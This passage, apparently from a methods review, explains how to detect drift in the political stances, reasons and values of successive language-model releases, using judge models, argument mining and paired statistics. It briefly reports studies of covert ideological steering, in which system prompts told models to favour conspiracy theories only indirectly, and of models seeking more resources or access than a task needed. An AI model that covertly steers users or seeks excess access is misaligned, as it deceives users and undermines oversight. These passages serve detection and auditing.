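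Using judges from different developers reduces the influence of any one judge's leanings. Chalkidis used three open-weight judges, from China, the European Union and the United States, and they agreed closely (0.91 on fill-in-the-blank prompts and 0.82 on model-written ones, where 1 is perfect agreement). Timoneda's two judges were also among the six systems being tested, but the main findings held when the results were recalculated with each judge alone. Timoneda's main analysis left out answers on which the judges disagreed. In a drift study, doing so could remove the hedged answers in which a change first appears.

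More votes from the same judge add little accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that taking five votes instead of one raised a small Qwen judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the judge mostly repeated its mistakes. Panels of different models also improved accuracy less than they would have if the models' errors had been independent.

### Combining a small human sample with many machine labels

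The simplest way to avoid judge error is to use only the answers that people have coded, but this wastes the information in thousands of machine labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. Fiedler gives a later version of it, PPI++, which in plain notation is:

θ = H + λ(P_all − P_sample)

H is the share of answers in a hand-coded sample that people label as supportive. P_all and P_sample are the shares that the judge labels as supportive in all the answers and in that sample. The weight λ sets how much the judge's labels count.

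Suppose the judge labels 41.5% of all version B's answers as support. In a random sample of 200, people label 52% as support and the judge labels 43%. The judge's two figures suggest the sample happens to contain slightly more support than the full set. With λ = 1, the estimate is 52 + (41.5 − 43) = 50.5%.

When the judge is poor, the best λ for PPI++ is close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human-labeled sample, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable. PPI++ still does not fully correct for a very bad judge. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at about 14 or 15 points, which was too high.

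Prediction-powered inference needs hand-coded answers that are representative of the version under study. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction also works when the share of supportive answers in the hand-coded set differs from the share in that version's answers, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. An investigator using this correction can therefore add extra examples of a rare stance to the hand-coded set.

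The judge helps only if it is accurate enough. Suppose a version's true support is 50%, the 200 hand-coded answers are split evenly between support and everything else, and the number of machine labels is very large. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a margin of error of about 4.8 points if the judge has 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity, and about 7.5 points if sensitivity is 75% instead. Hand-coding 200 random answers without the judge gives 6.9 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none was good enough for their correction to beat human labels alone.

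Other estimators suit more complicated designs. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes design-based supervised learning, a method by Egami and colleagues that corrects regressions as well as simple shares. It works no matter how biased the judge is, as long as the investigator knows each answer's chance of being hand-coded and that chance is never close to zero. The investigator can therefore send more of the hedged answers to human coders without distorting the result.

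Ordinary confidence intervals also assume that the investigator did not use the results to decide when to stop coding. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method that removes this restriction, so coders can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. The machine labels help determine which answers the coders check next.

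## Finding the arguments and values behind a stance

A model's reasons can change while its stance scores stay the same, as in the earlier immigration example. This matters to anyone who disagrees with the model. Suppose an older version opposes the death penalty mostly because courts make mistakes, and a newer version opposes it just as often but mostly because the state has no right to kill. Someone who thinks DNA testing has made wrongful convictions rare could use that argument against the older version's main reason, but it wouldn't address the newer version's.

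Neutral answers can also change between versions. One version might open with the case for the death penalty and devote three of its five reasons to that side, while the next does the same for the case against. A judge model could reasonably label both answers neutral. To catch the change, an investigator has to record which reasons each answer gives, for which side and in what order.

### Mining one answer

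Suppose someone asks whether the country should bring back the death penalty, and a model replies: "No. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and nobody can undo an execution. Death penalty cases also cost more than life imprisonment. Supporters say executions deter murder, but murder rates are no higher where the penalty doesn't exist."

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, divide the analysis into small tasks for a language model. The model first lists the parts of the text that belong to the argument. It can then rewrite each part so that it makes sense alone, which turns "No" into a full claim. Next it picks the main conclusion, looks for the parts that support or attack it, and repeats the search for each part it finds. Doing this by hand for the reply above gives six parts:

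| Part | Claim | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The country should not bring back the death penalty | Main conclusion |
| 2 | Courts sometimes convict innocent people | Supports 1 together with 3 |
| 3 | Nobody can undo an execution | Supports 1 together with 2 |
| 4 | Death penalty cases cost more than life imprisonment | Supports 1 on its own |
| 5 | Executions deter murder | Attacks 1 |
| 6 | Murder rates are no higher without the penalty | Attacks 5 |

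Parts 2 and 3 are linked premises because neither is much of a reason without the other. Part 6 is a rebuttal because it directly contradicts part 5. Someone who replied instead that life imprisonment deters murder equally well would be making an undercut, because they would accept that executions deter murder but deny that this is a reason to have them.

The argument also relies on an unstated premise, that the state should not risk killing innocent people. *GroundWork* (2026) notes that texts often omit such assumptions. Pirozelli and colleagues' system can suggest them, though some of its suggestions may be trivial. A drift study should count stated reasons separately from suggested premises, because the suggested premises come from the model doing the extraction.

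The investigator next groups similar reasons across answers. Another answer might say that new evidence has cleared people on death row, which makes the same point as parts 2 and 3. The investigator assigns the code "risk of executing the innocent" to both answers, then calculates the share of each version's answers that contain it. Part 5 needs a note that the answer mentions deterrence only to reject it, so that deterrence isn't counted as a reason in favour of the death penalty.

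In this invented result, the stance is stable and the reasons are not:

| Share of answers | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose the death penalty | 80% | 80% |
| Risk of executing the innocent | 60% | 25% |
| Cost | 35% | 10% |
| Deterrence is unproven | 30% | 30% |
| The state has no right to kill | 10% | 65% |

The reasons add up to more than 100% because one answer can give several.

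### Frames and human values

Reasons are specific to a topic, so they are hard to compare across topics such as the death penalty and immigration. A frame is more general. It is the aspect of an issue that a text emphasises, such as economics or morality. In the table above, version A's argument about cost uses an economic frame and version B's main argument uses a moral one.

In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) conducted an early study that measured stance and framing together in models' output. They had 11 open-weight models write 1,000 news headlines on each of 14 topics. To find a model's stance, they had it write headlines for and against the policy at issue, then measured which set its ordinary headlines resembled more. To study framing, they used 15 frames that Boydstun and colleagues had developed for policy debates. They also recorded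 which people, places and institutions the headlines mentioned, and in what tone.

Models with the same stance often emphasised different things. The 7B and 13B sizes of Llama 2 both supported same-sex marriage, but legalisation featured in 15% of the 7B model's headlines on the subject and 32% of the 13B model's. The two sizes differed in stance on three of the ten topics Bang and colleagues measured it for.

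To measure drift, the stance half of this method needs to use one shared set of example headlines for both versions. Each model wrote its own examples for and against, so a successor that wrote more extreme ones could get a different score even if its ordinary headlines had stayed the same. Headlines also leave out most of the reasoning in a full answer.

Value classifiers identify the principle that a reason appeals to. In the ValueEval shared tasks, which began in 2023, research teams compete to build the best classifier for the same data. The 2023 task used arguments that people had labelled with values such as security and tradition. Suppose the reason given in a model's answers changes between versions from "courts convict innocent people" to "poor defendants get worse lawyers". Both reasons appeal to justice, so a value classifier might show no change. Using argument mining as well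 would show whether the principles in the answers had changed or only the examples. People wrote the arguments in the 2023 task, so an investigator should check such a classifier on model answers before relying on it.

### Recurring justifications

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) looked for common reasons without preparing a list in advance. They collected 156,240 answers to the 62 Political Compass propositions from six models, using 420 combinations of instructions and personas, such as a far-left person. They then searched about 70,000 free-text answers for "tropes", meaning justifications that recur in similar words.

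For each proposition, the researchers separated the supporting answers from the opposing ones and split both into sentences. They converted each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings, and used an algorithm to group nearby embeddings into clusters. They dropped very small and very large clusters and represented each remaining one by its most central sentence. GPT-4o mini then removed clusters that contained no justification, such as those that only stated agreement, which left 584 tropes.

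Most of these tropes appeared in answers from at least two models, and closely related models shared more of them. On questions about social values, 32 tropes appeared under far-left, mainstream and far-right personas. One was that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances and has medical benefits. Wright and colleagues separated answers on the two sides of a proposition before clustering them, so each trope comes from only one side. The overlap therefore shows that personas with very different multiple-choice results sometimes reached the same conclusion for the same reason in free text. Wright and colleagues conclude that similar justifications appear even when stances differ, but the overlap does not show personas using the same reason for opposite conclusions.

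The trope that love deserves recognition regardless of gender appeared 6 times in the data for Llama 2 and 59 times for Llama 3. The increase might reflect a real change in reasons, but the two models also differed in size, and Llama 3's wording may have varied less. The clustering and filtering discarded 95% of the 570,000 sentences, so a reason could appear to have disappeared from a version when it was still there in many different wordings.

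The quality checks gave mixed results. One model classified 92% of the sentences as supporting the trope they had been grouped under. In a second, stricter check, 47% clearly implied the trope, 52% were neutral and under 1% contradicted it. Wright and colleagues warn that the clusters are sensitive to the algorithm's settings.

### How reliable the extraction is

Language models can now do each step of argument mining from instructions alone, but their accuracy depends heavily on the length of the text. Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on 42 textbook arguments averaging 332 characters, about the length of the death penalty reply above. It found the right conclusion in 92.5% of cases. It found the right links in 80.6%, counting only arguments in which it had found at least two of the correct parts. It could not handle unstated conclusions, which is a problem for balanced answers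 that never give a verdict.

On student essays, which are much longer, the system scored 33 out of 100 for finding the parts of the argument, compared with 85 for an earlier specialised system. Its score for linking them was below 1. This test counted a part as correct only if it began and ended at exactly the right words, which is stricter than a drift study needs. But even when the researchers supplied the correct parts, the linking score rose only to 23. They also saw "considerable variability" in the argument structures from one run to the next. Someone comparing two versions of a model could mistake that variability for a change in the model's reasons.

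Other tests also suggest caution. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 46 tasks involving arguments. GPT-4.1 did best, but on the mining tasks it averaged only 0.60 out of 1 with examples in the prompt and 0.54 without them. Judging how similar two arguments are matters for grouping reasons. On that task, GPT-4.1 scored 0.44 without examples, while a smaller Mistral model trained for the task scored 0.64.

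Newer models may do better than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.2 and found that the GPT family outperformed Llama and DeepSeek on two datasets. The choice of extraction model affects the results, so an investigator should use the same extraction model and prompt for every version.

An easier task is to give the model a list of reasons and ask whether each one appears in the answer. This loses the links between the parts of an argument, but comparing versions usually doesn't require them. People still need to check a sample from each version, as they do for stance labels.

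### Values in real conversations

A survey shows which reasons a model gives when answering an investigator's questions, but developers can also study the conversations people actually have with it. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied a week of Claude conversations from February 2025 at Anthropic. From 700,000 conversations, they kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in the assistant's messages, describing each value in a few words.

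Huang and colleagues use "value" to mean any consideration that seems to guide a response, so the 3,307 values they identified range from "clarity" to "filial piety". The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. These two values describe how Claude works more than what it thinks about public policy.

Human reviewers approved the extracted values in 98.8% of 80 conversations. This figure probably overstates how reliable the extraction is, because the reviewers saw the model's labels before judging them, and the researchers did not test whether reviewers agreed with one another. It was also hard to separate Claude's values from those in text it wrote on request. If a user asks for a prayer, for example, the extraction may list religious devotion as one of Claude's values.

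The study included a comparison of versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet shared eight of their ten most common values. Claude 3 Opus differed more, and it strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of conversations, compared with 3.0% for 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1% for 3.7 Sonnet. But people used Opus for different work, including a large share of academic papers and fiction. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the models on similar tasks, using their main sample, which was 91% 3.5 Sonnet, to stand in for that model:

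| Strong resistance to the user's values | Mostly 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

In both matched tasks, Opus resisted slightly less often than the Sonnet models. The overall gap may therefore come largely from differences in what people asked, although two tasks are too few to be sure. In creative writing, Opus still strongly supported users' values more often, at 58.7% compared with 40.2% and 37.2% for the Sonnet models.

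Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, also compared versions. Researchers merged the 3,307 values into a fixed list of 339 and had a model mark which were present in each of 309,815 conversations, drawn in equal numbers from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They then reduced the 339 values to four axes, such as deference versus caution, based on which values tended to appear together. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

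Opus 4.7 succeeded Opus 4.6, so comparing them shows a change between releases. On average, Opus 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.09 standard deviations and Opus 4.7 towards caution by 0.24, a difference of 0.33. They differed by 0.31 on the axis from brevity to depth, with Opus 4.7 giving more of its reasoning. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with the variation across conversations.

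The four axes capture only 15% of the variation that remains after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, so a large change in a rarer value could go unnoticed. Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and was also one of the three models studied. Anthropic reports that the results match how its staff and users describe the models, but The Decoder points out that a match with the company's own descriptions is not an independent check. Controlling for task and topic does not remove differences in length, so if Opus 4.7 writes longer answers, that could account for some of its lean towards depth.

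### Comparing the reasons of two versions

Few researchers seem to have used argument mining to compare successive releases of one model. Anthropic's comparison covers general values and does not show which arguments Claude gives on a political question. The Llama counts come from a study with another purpose. Researchers have done some testing of the individual steps, but little of the whole procedure.

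The most dependable approach is a fixed codebook, which lists each reason with a definition and examples. The investigator should build it from a mixed sample of both versions' answers, without knowing which version wrote which. If the codebook were based only on the older version, reasons that appear only in the newer version would fall under "other". In later waves, a growing "other" category is a sign that the codebook needs new entries. After adding them, the investigator should recode the earlier answers too.

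When nobody knows which reasons to expect, the investigator can instead pool the sentences from both versions, cluster them together, and count each version's share of each cluster. Clustering the versions separately would produce groups that might not match. Even joint clustering can split one reason in two if the versions phrase it differently. Someone should therefore read every cluster that comes almost entirely from one version and merge it with its counterpart if there is one.

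The main result is the share of answers that give each reason. Counting sentences instead would favour a version that repeats itself. Longer answers can still distort the shares, as in this invented example with 100 answers from each version:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons per answer | 2 | 4 |
| Answers that mention wrongful convictions | 50% | 75% |
| Wrongful convictions as a share of all reasons | 25% | 19% |

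Reporting both figures shows that Version B mentions wrongful convictions in more of its answers but gives them less weight among its reasons. The investigator can also compare answers of similar length, or use a separate set of questions to ask both versions for their most important reason. For balanced answers, the record should include which side comes first and how many reasons each side gets.

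To check whether style affects the coding, the investigator can tell another model to rewrite a sample of version A's answers in version B's style while keeping every reason. Once a person has confirmed that the reasons are intact, the investigator codes the rewritten answers as usual. If the shares of the reasons move towards version B's, style is affecting the coding. Coding the same original answers twice shows how much the extraction varies, and coding two batches of answers from version A shows that variation plus the model's own randomness.

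## Telling a real shift from noise

Two samples of answers from the same snapshot almost never give exactly the same score. Before reporting drift, an investigator has to show that the difference between two versions is larger than the survey would produce by chance. The statistics are standard, but investigators can easily mistake repeated answers to one question for independent evidence.

### Where the noise comes from

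*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) distinguishes answer noise from question noise. Answer noise is the variation between a model's answers to the same question. Question noise arises because a survey contains only some of the questions the investigator could have asked, so a different set of 200 questions about immigration would give a somewhat different average shift. Asking each question more times reduces answer noise but not question noise.

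Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove random variation in answers. Suppose version A supports a policy in 45% of its answers and version B in 55%. At temperature zero, each version would tend to give only its more common answer, so this 10-point shift would look like a complete reversal, while a shift from 55% to 95% wouldn't show up.

Question wording also adds noise, and answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to be correlated. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

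Estimates of how much variability the judge adds depend on which sources of error they include. When Kaplan had one judge model score 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and scoring accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. But those figures don't reflect how the results would change with a different judge or scoring prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that confidence intervals that ignore those two choices become less reliable as the sample grows, because they keep narrowing around a figure that depends partly on which judge the analyst picked. Using one judge and one prompt for both versions removes much of this problem, unless the judge misreads one version's answers more often than the other's.

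The computers that run the model can also affect the readings. Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between rented servers.

### The null test

In a null test, the investigator treats two samples from the same snapshot as if they came from different versions and runs the full analysis on them. The estimated shift should be close to zero, and its 95% interval should include zero in about 19 of 20 such tests.

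Kaplan surveyed each of 40 model configurations twice, with questions about whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task required. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance.

Passing one null test is weak evidence that an analysis is reliable, since an analysis that raised false alarms 30% of the time would still pass 70% of the time. Repeating the test on several snapshots and topics gives stronger evidence. The two samples in each test should also differ in every incidental way that the samples in the real comparison will, such as the day, the server and the order of the questions. For example, Vasilyev's same-day runs shared a question order, so they understated the noise between days.

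### Comparing the same items

Suppose a survey has 200 items, and each version answers each item 30 times, in five wordings with six runs of each. Average support is close to 50%, and it is 5 points higher in version B. The analysis has four steps:

1. For each item, subtract version A's share of supportive answers from version B's. This gives 200 differences.
2. Average the differences. The mean shift is 5 points.
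3. Calculate their standard deviation, which here is 30 points, and divide it by √200. The standard error is 2.1 points.
4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 9.2 points.

This is a paired comparison because it compares the versions item by item. Some items get high support from both versions and others get low support from both, and subtracting removes that variation. If support varied between items with a standard deviation of 40 points in each version, an unpaired comparison would have a standard error of 4.0 points, and its interval would include zero. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that on a coding test with 164 questions, two models had to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing the questions and averaging several answers to each reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

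Thirty answers to an item about rent control mostly repeat the model's position on rent control, so the 6,000 answers per version are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of only 0.9 points and an interval from 3.2 to 6.8. That standard error is still useful as an upper limit on the answer noise, and it supports the narrow claim that average support on these 200 items, in these wordings, has risen. A claim about the model's views on similar questions needs the standard error of 2.1.

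The investigator can get nearly the same interval by resampling whole items. A program draws 200 items at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all 60 answers to each. It calculates the mean shift, repeats this 10,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual answers instead would make the interval too narrow.

Items can also be related to one another. Suppose the 200 items cover ten topics, with 20 items each, and the shifts of two items on the same topic have a correlation of 0.1. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the standard error rises from 2.1 to 3.6 points. The interval now includes zero, so the survey no longer supports a claim about politics in general. Miller gives a formula that needs no assumed correlation:

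SE = (1/n) × √(sum over topics of (sum of (dᵢ − d̄) within the topic)²)

Here n is the number of items, dᵢ is the difference for item i, and d̄ is the mean difference. Miller found that this kind of correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The formula is unreliable with only a few topics. With ten, it may be better to report each topic separately and limit the claim to those topics.

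In a null test with 30 answers per item, answer noise alone would give the differences a standard deviation of at most 13 points. The standard deviation of 30 points in the example is far higher, so many items must have moved, some up and some down. The investigator can be confident that the answers changed, but much less confident about the size of the average shift.

### The smallest detectable shift

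Survey results should include the smallest shift the survey could reliably detect. By convention, this is the true shift that would produce a significant result 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors, or about 6 points in the example. The observed shift of 5 points is still significant, because significance requires only 1.96 standard errors. But if the true shift were 4 points, the survey would miss it about half the time.

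Miller's formula for the smallest detectable shift, δ, shows what would improve it:

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/n)

ω² is the variance of the true differences between items, σ² is the average variance of a version's answers to one item, K is the number of answers per item and n is the number of items. More answers shrink only the σ² terms, whereas more items shrink everything. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

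The 200-item survey would therefore be more precise if its 6,000 answers per version were spread over more items. With 600 similar items and 10 answers to each, the standard error would be at most 1.4 points, and the survey could detect a shift of about 4 points. Writing 400 more good items takes work, but the survey would still need only the same number of answers.

With Kaplan's 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the same kind of answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models with more varied answers. Detecting shifts half as large would take four times as many questions. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can run paired and clustered comparisons from saved question-level results.

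### Checking the survey with a known change

The formula assumes that the items and the judge respond to a real change. An investigator can check this by creating a change of known size and seeing whether the survey detects it. Kaplan did so by fine-tuning models on data with a fixed share of subtly harmful advice.

A simpler method works for closed models too. The investigator adds a system prompt that pushes a snapshot towards one side, then mixes some of the resulting answers into an ordinary sample from the same snapshot. If the prompt raises support by 40 points, replacing one ordinary answer in eight with a steered one creates a 5-point shift. People should code a sample of the steered answers to estimate the 40 points, because using the judge's estimate would hide the judge's errors. Repeating this with different shares of steered answers shows the smallest change the whole procedure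 can detect. If it regularly misses a 10-point change, the likely causes are items that don't touch on the issue or a judge that labels too many answers neutral.

Dima and colleagues similarly used mixtures to find how much of a body of text could come from a different model before their test detected the change.

### Supporting a claim of no change

A small survey may miss a real change, so a non-significant result does not show that a model stayed the same. Barmettler's comparison of 12 pairs of models, for example, could easily have missed one.

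An equivalence bound makes a claim of stability testable. The investigator calculates a 90% interval for the shift and reports the smallest range centered on zero that contains it. Suppose another pair of versions has a mean shift of 0.5 points, again with a standard error of 2.1. The 90% interval runs from −3.0 to 4.0, so the bound is ±4 points. The interval is 90% because the claim combines two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a larger rise and one to rule out a larger fall.

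The investigator should decide in advance how large a shift would matter. With a limit of 5 points, this result supports a claim of no important change, but with a limit of 3 points it is inconclusive. Kaplan used ±5 points as a reference but did not set it as a formal limit before measuring, so it is better to rely on the bounds themselves than on whether they fall within ±5 points. One fine-tuned model stayed within ±3 points of its comparison model on the questions about seeking resources, but Kaplan could not rule out a 5-point shift for some others.

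Individual items can shift a lot even when the average change is tightly bounded, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A claim that nothing changed therefore also requires the spread of the item differences to be no larger than in the null test.

### Four open release lines against a no-drift reference

Averaging the size of each change, regardless of direction, prevents rises and falls from cancelling out. But noise makes this average greater than zero even when the model's expressed values haven't changed, so interpreting it requires an estimate of the average that noise alone would produce.

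In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how benchmark scores changed across three successive generations of four lineages of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, each with 200 fixed questions in three prompt styles, for about 36,000 answers in all. Scores changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points from one generation to the next, and 47.5% of the changes were declines.

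To estimate how much scores would change from noise alone, Fan and colleagues assumed that all three generations in a lineage had the same underlying accuracy on a given benchmark and prompt style. They simulated new scores from that shared accuracy 5,000 times and measured the average change each time. The mean was 2.22 points, and only one simulation in a thousand exceeded 3.30. The observed change was 3.6 times the simulated mean. It stayed between 6.36 and 9.43 points when they left out any one benchmark or lineage, or counted unreadable answers as wrong. In the five transitions where the model's size stayed the same, the observed change was 7.68 points.

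The simulation treats every answer as independent, although each model answered the same questions in three styles. Fan and colleagues had kept only total scores, so they could not run a paired analysis, and they present the ratio as a description instead of a significance test. Repeating the questions probably doesn't explain the result. Even if a model's answers had been identical in all three styles, the reference would rise only by a factor of √3, to about 3.8 points, less than half the observed change.

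It is less clear what changed. Qwen's score on the truthfulness benchmark went from 42.5% to 51.3% and then to 24.7%. The audit cut replies off at 64 tokens, and one prompt style asked the model to reason before choosing a letter, so a newer model that reasons longer might lose points without being less truthful. Four of the five benchmarks were also modified from the originals. The audit is good evidence that one generation's score is a poor predictor of the next generation's. It did not measure political stances, and all the models were small, with at most 12 billion weights.

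### A test that needs no stance labels

An investigator can also test whether two batches of text differ without judging which view each answer supports. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) used this approach to look for ideological steering of chatbots. They adapted a test that Levin and colleagues designed to detect whether two services use the same system prompt.

The investigator asks the model a few open questions many times on each of two occasions. A program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. It then averages the embeddings from each occasion and calculates how similar the two averages are.

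A permutation test then shows whether that similarity is unusually low. For each question, the program pools the answers from both occasions, shuffles them, and splits them into two new groups of the original size. It repeats this many times, recalculating the similarity each time. If nothing has changed, the real grouping is equivalent to another random split. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the groups are no more similar than the real ones, and a p-value below 5% counts as a change.

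Kröger and Barkett simulated steering by changing the system prompt. In the first experiment, they added one of 20 religious or non-religious worldviews to a neutral prompt, for example by telling the model that it was a Christian who believed in the Bible. In the second, the prompt made the model sympathetic to one of 20 political controversies or conspiracy theories but told it to show this only indirectly. The questions were about general politics, such as economic inequality and schools, and never mentioned the controversy or theory. The third experiment used Grok 4's published system prompt and a version they rewrote to favour a conservative Christian worldview. Each experiment had five questions and included control pairs in which the prompt stayed the same.

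| Steering | Model | Steered pairs missed | False alarms in control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldview | GPT-4o mini | 4 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Worldview | GPT-4o | 4 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Worldview | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Controversy | GPT-4o mini | 0 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Controversy | GPT-4o | 0 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Controversy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Rewritten Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 13 |
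| Total | | 10 of 454 | 5 of 196 |

The test missed 2.2% of the steered pairs and raised false alarms in 2.6% of the controls, which is consistent with its 5% threshold. These are strong results for a test that uses five questions and no human labels. But telling a model to adopt a worldview is a large intervention, and all 37 Grok detections involve the same rewritten prompt. Kröger and Barkett did not test fine-tuning or a real update.

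The test cannot show how the answers changed, because it measures only how far apart the two averages are. The averages could move apart because the answers became more conservative, more progressive, shorter or more formal. In one of the paper's examples, a neutral prompt produced an answer on abortion with bulleted lists of common ground and points of division, while a steered prompt produced paragraphs in favour of protecting the unborn. The embeddings could reflect the layout as well as the argument. Kröger and Barkett note that even typing errors in a system prompt can make the test detect a change, and suggest following it with methods that measure political positions.

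The test is therefore best suited to detecting silent changes, where any alarm is worth investigating. After a release change it would probably raise an alarm nearly every time, because a new model usually writes differently. Because the shuffling stays within each question, the test accounts for answer noise but not question noise, so a significant result applies only to those five questions.

### Testing every week

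Repeated testing produces false alarms even when each test is sound. An investigator who tests 20 topics a week for 36 weeks runs 720 tests. If the model never changes, about 36 of them will be significant at the 5% level. If the investigator compares every week's results with the same baseline sample, the false alarms will also tend to cluster, because a baseline that happens to be low on one topic can make that topic's scores look elevated for weeks.

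The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/720, or about 0.00007. This limits the chance of even one false alarm in the whole series to 5%, but it makes real changes harder to detect. For a test as precise as the 200-item example, the smallest detectable shift would rise from 6 points to about 10.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms. With 20 topics in one week, the investigator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them, in order, with 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and so on up to 0.05. They then find the last p-value below its threshold and flag that topic and every topic before it.

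Small shifts on many topics may be significant only in combination. Dima and colleagues use Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of k independent p-values:

Ψ = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k)

Fisher's method combines the p-values from k topics into one statistic, Ψ, which is minus twice the sum of their natural logarithms. If nothing has changed and the p-values are independent, Ψ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Five topics with p-values of 0.1 each give Ψ = 23.0 and a combined p-value of 0.011. A server fault that affected all five topics on the same day would make their p-values dependent, so the combined p-value would no longer be valid.

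Another option is to retest whatever raises an alarm. If the retest uses new answers from both versions, only about 1 of the 36 false alarms would be significant again in the same direction. If the older version is no longer available, the investigator must have held back half of its saved answers from the first test.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test designed for continuous use. It works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that two versions' scores differ. After each batch of answers, a small neural network uses the earlier batches to choose the next bet. If the versions behave the same, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The investigator can therefore check after every batch and raise an alarm at 20 dollars. For 20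 topics, raising the threshold to 400 dollars keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The test also has a tolerance setting for ignoring differences too small to matter.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models, comparing how toxic their replies were before and after fine-tuning to remove their safety training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the smallest changes to Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The test could use stance scores instead of toxicity scores. However, each batch needs unused answers from both versions, so after an unannounced change, an investigator can continue only until the saved answers from the old version run out.

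The number of comparisons also grows with the number of versions. Six versions form 15 pairs, and only five of them are successive releases. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends analysing all the versions in one statistical model that accounts for the shared questions, then correcting for the number of pairs. An investigator interested only in changes from one release to the next can decide in advance to test just those five pairs.

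### Step or trend

A confirmed shift may have happened suddenly or gradually. A sudden shift suggests that the provider replaced or reconfigured the model, and evaluators can check its date against release notes. Comparing only the first and last weeks cannot distinguish a sudden shift from a gradual one, and fitting a straight line can make a sudden shift look gradual.

Suppose weekly support for a policy is 60, 61, 59, 60, 50, 51, 49 and 50%. A single drop after week 4, with support flat before and after it, explains 98% of the variation. A straight line falling by about 2 points a week explains 78%, which could be mistaken for good evidence of a gradual trend.

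Vasilyev's measure of drift, the average difference between answers a given number of days apart, can also make a step look gradual. Mistral's curve rose steadily over the month even though most of the change happened on day 15 of 30. Only 1 in 29 pairs of days one day apart spans that date, compared with half of the pairs ten days apart and all of the pairs 16 days apart. On five of the eight measures, though, the ranges of the daily averages before and after the change did not overlap.

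An investigator who searches the data for the date with the largest step will find an apparent step even in pure noise. One remedy is to shuffle the weeks many times, search each shuffled series for its largest step, and see how often that step is as large as the one in the original data. Another is to take the date from outside the data. Vasilyev used the release date of Opus 5.5 to test for a shift in Claude Opus 5, and the difference was significant on 11 of 12 measures.

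Shuffling days is valid only if neighbouring days are no more alike than distant ones. Vasilyev compared the six days on which Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff with all 475,020 ways of choosing 6 days out of 29, and found very small p-values. But those six days fell within one week, and any week-long disturbance would have affected most of them. A more cautious test would slide the same pattern of days along the calendar. The pattern fits in only 24 positions in a 30-day month, so the p-value could not fall below about 0.04.

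A gradual trend can also appear when the provider moves users from one fixed version to another over several weeks. Surveying the model through several accounts would reveal this, because the answers from each account would change abruptly, with the date varying by account.

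## What audits of released models have found

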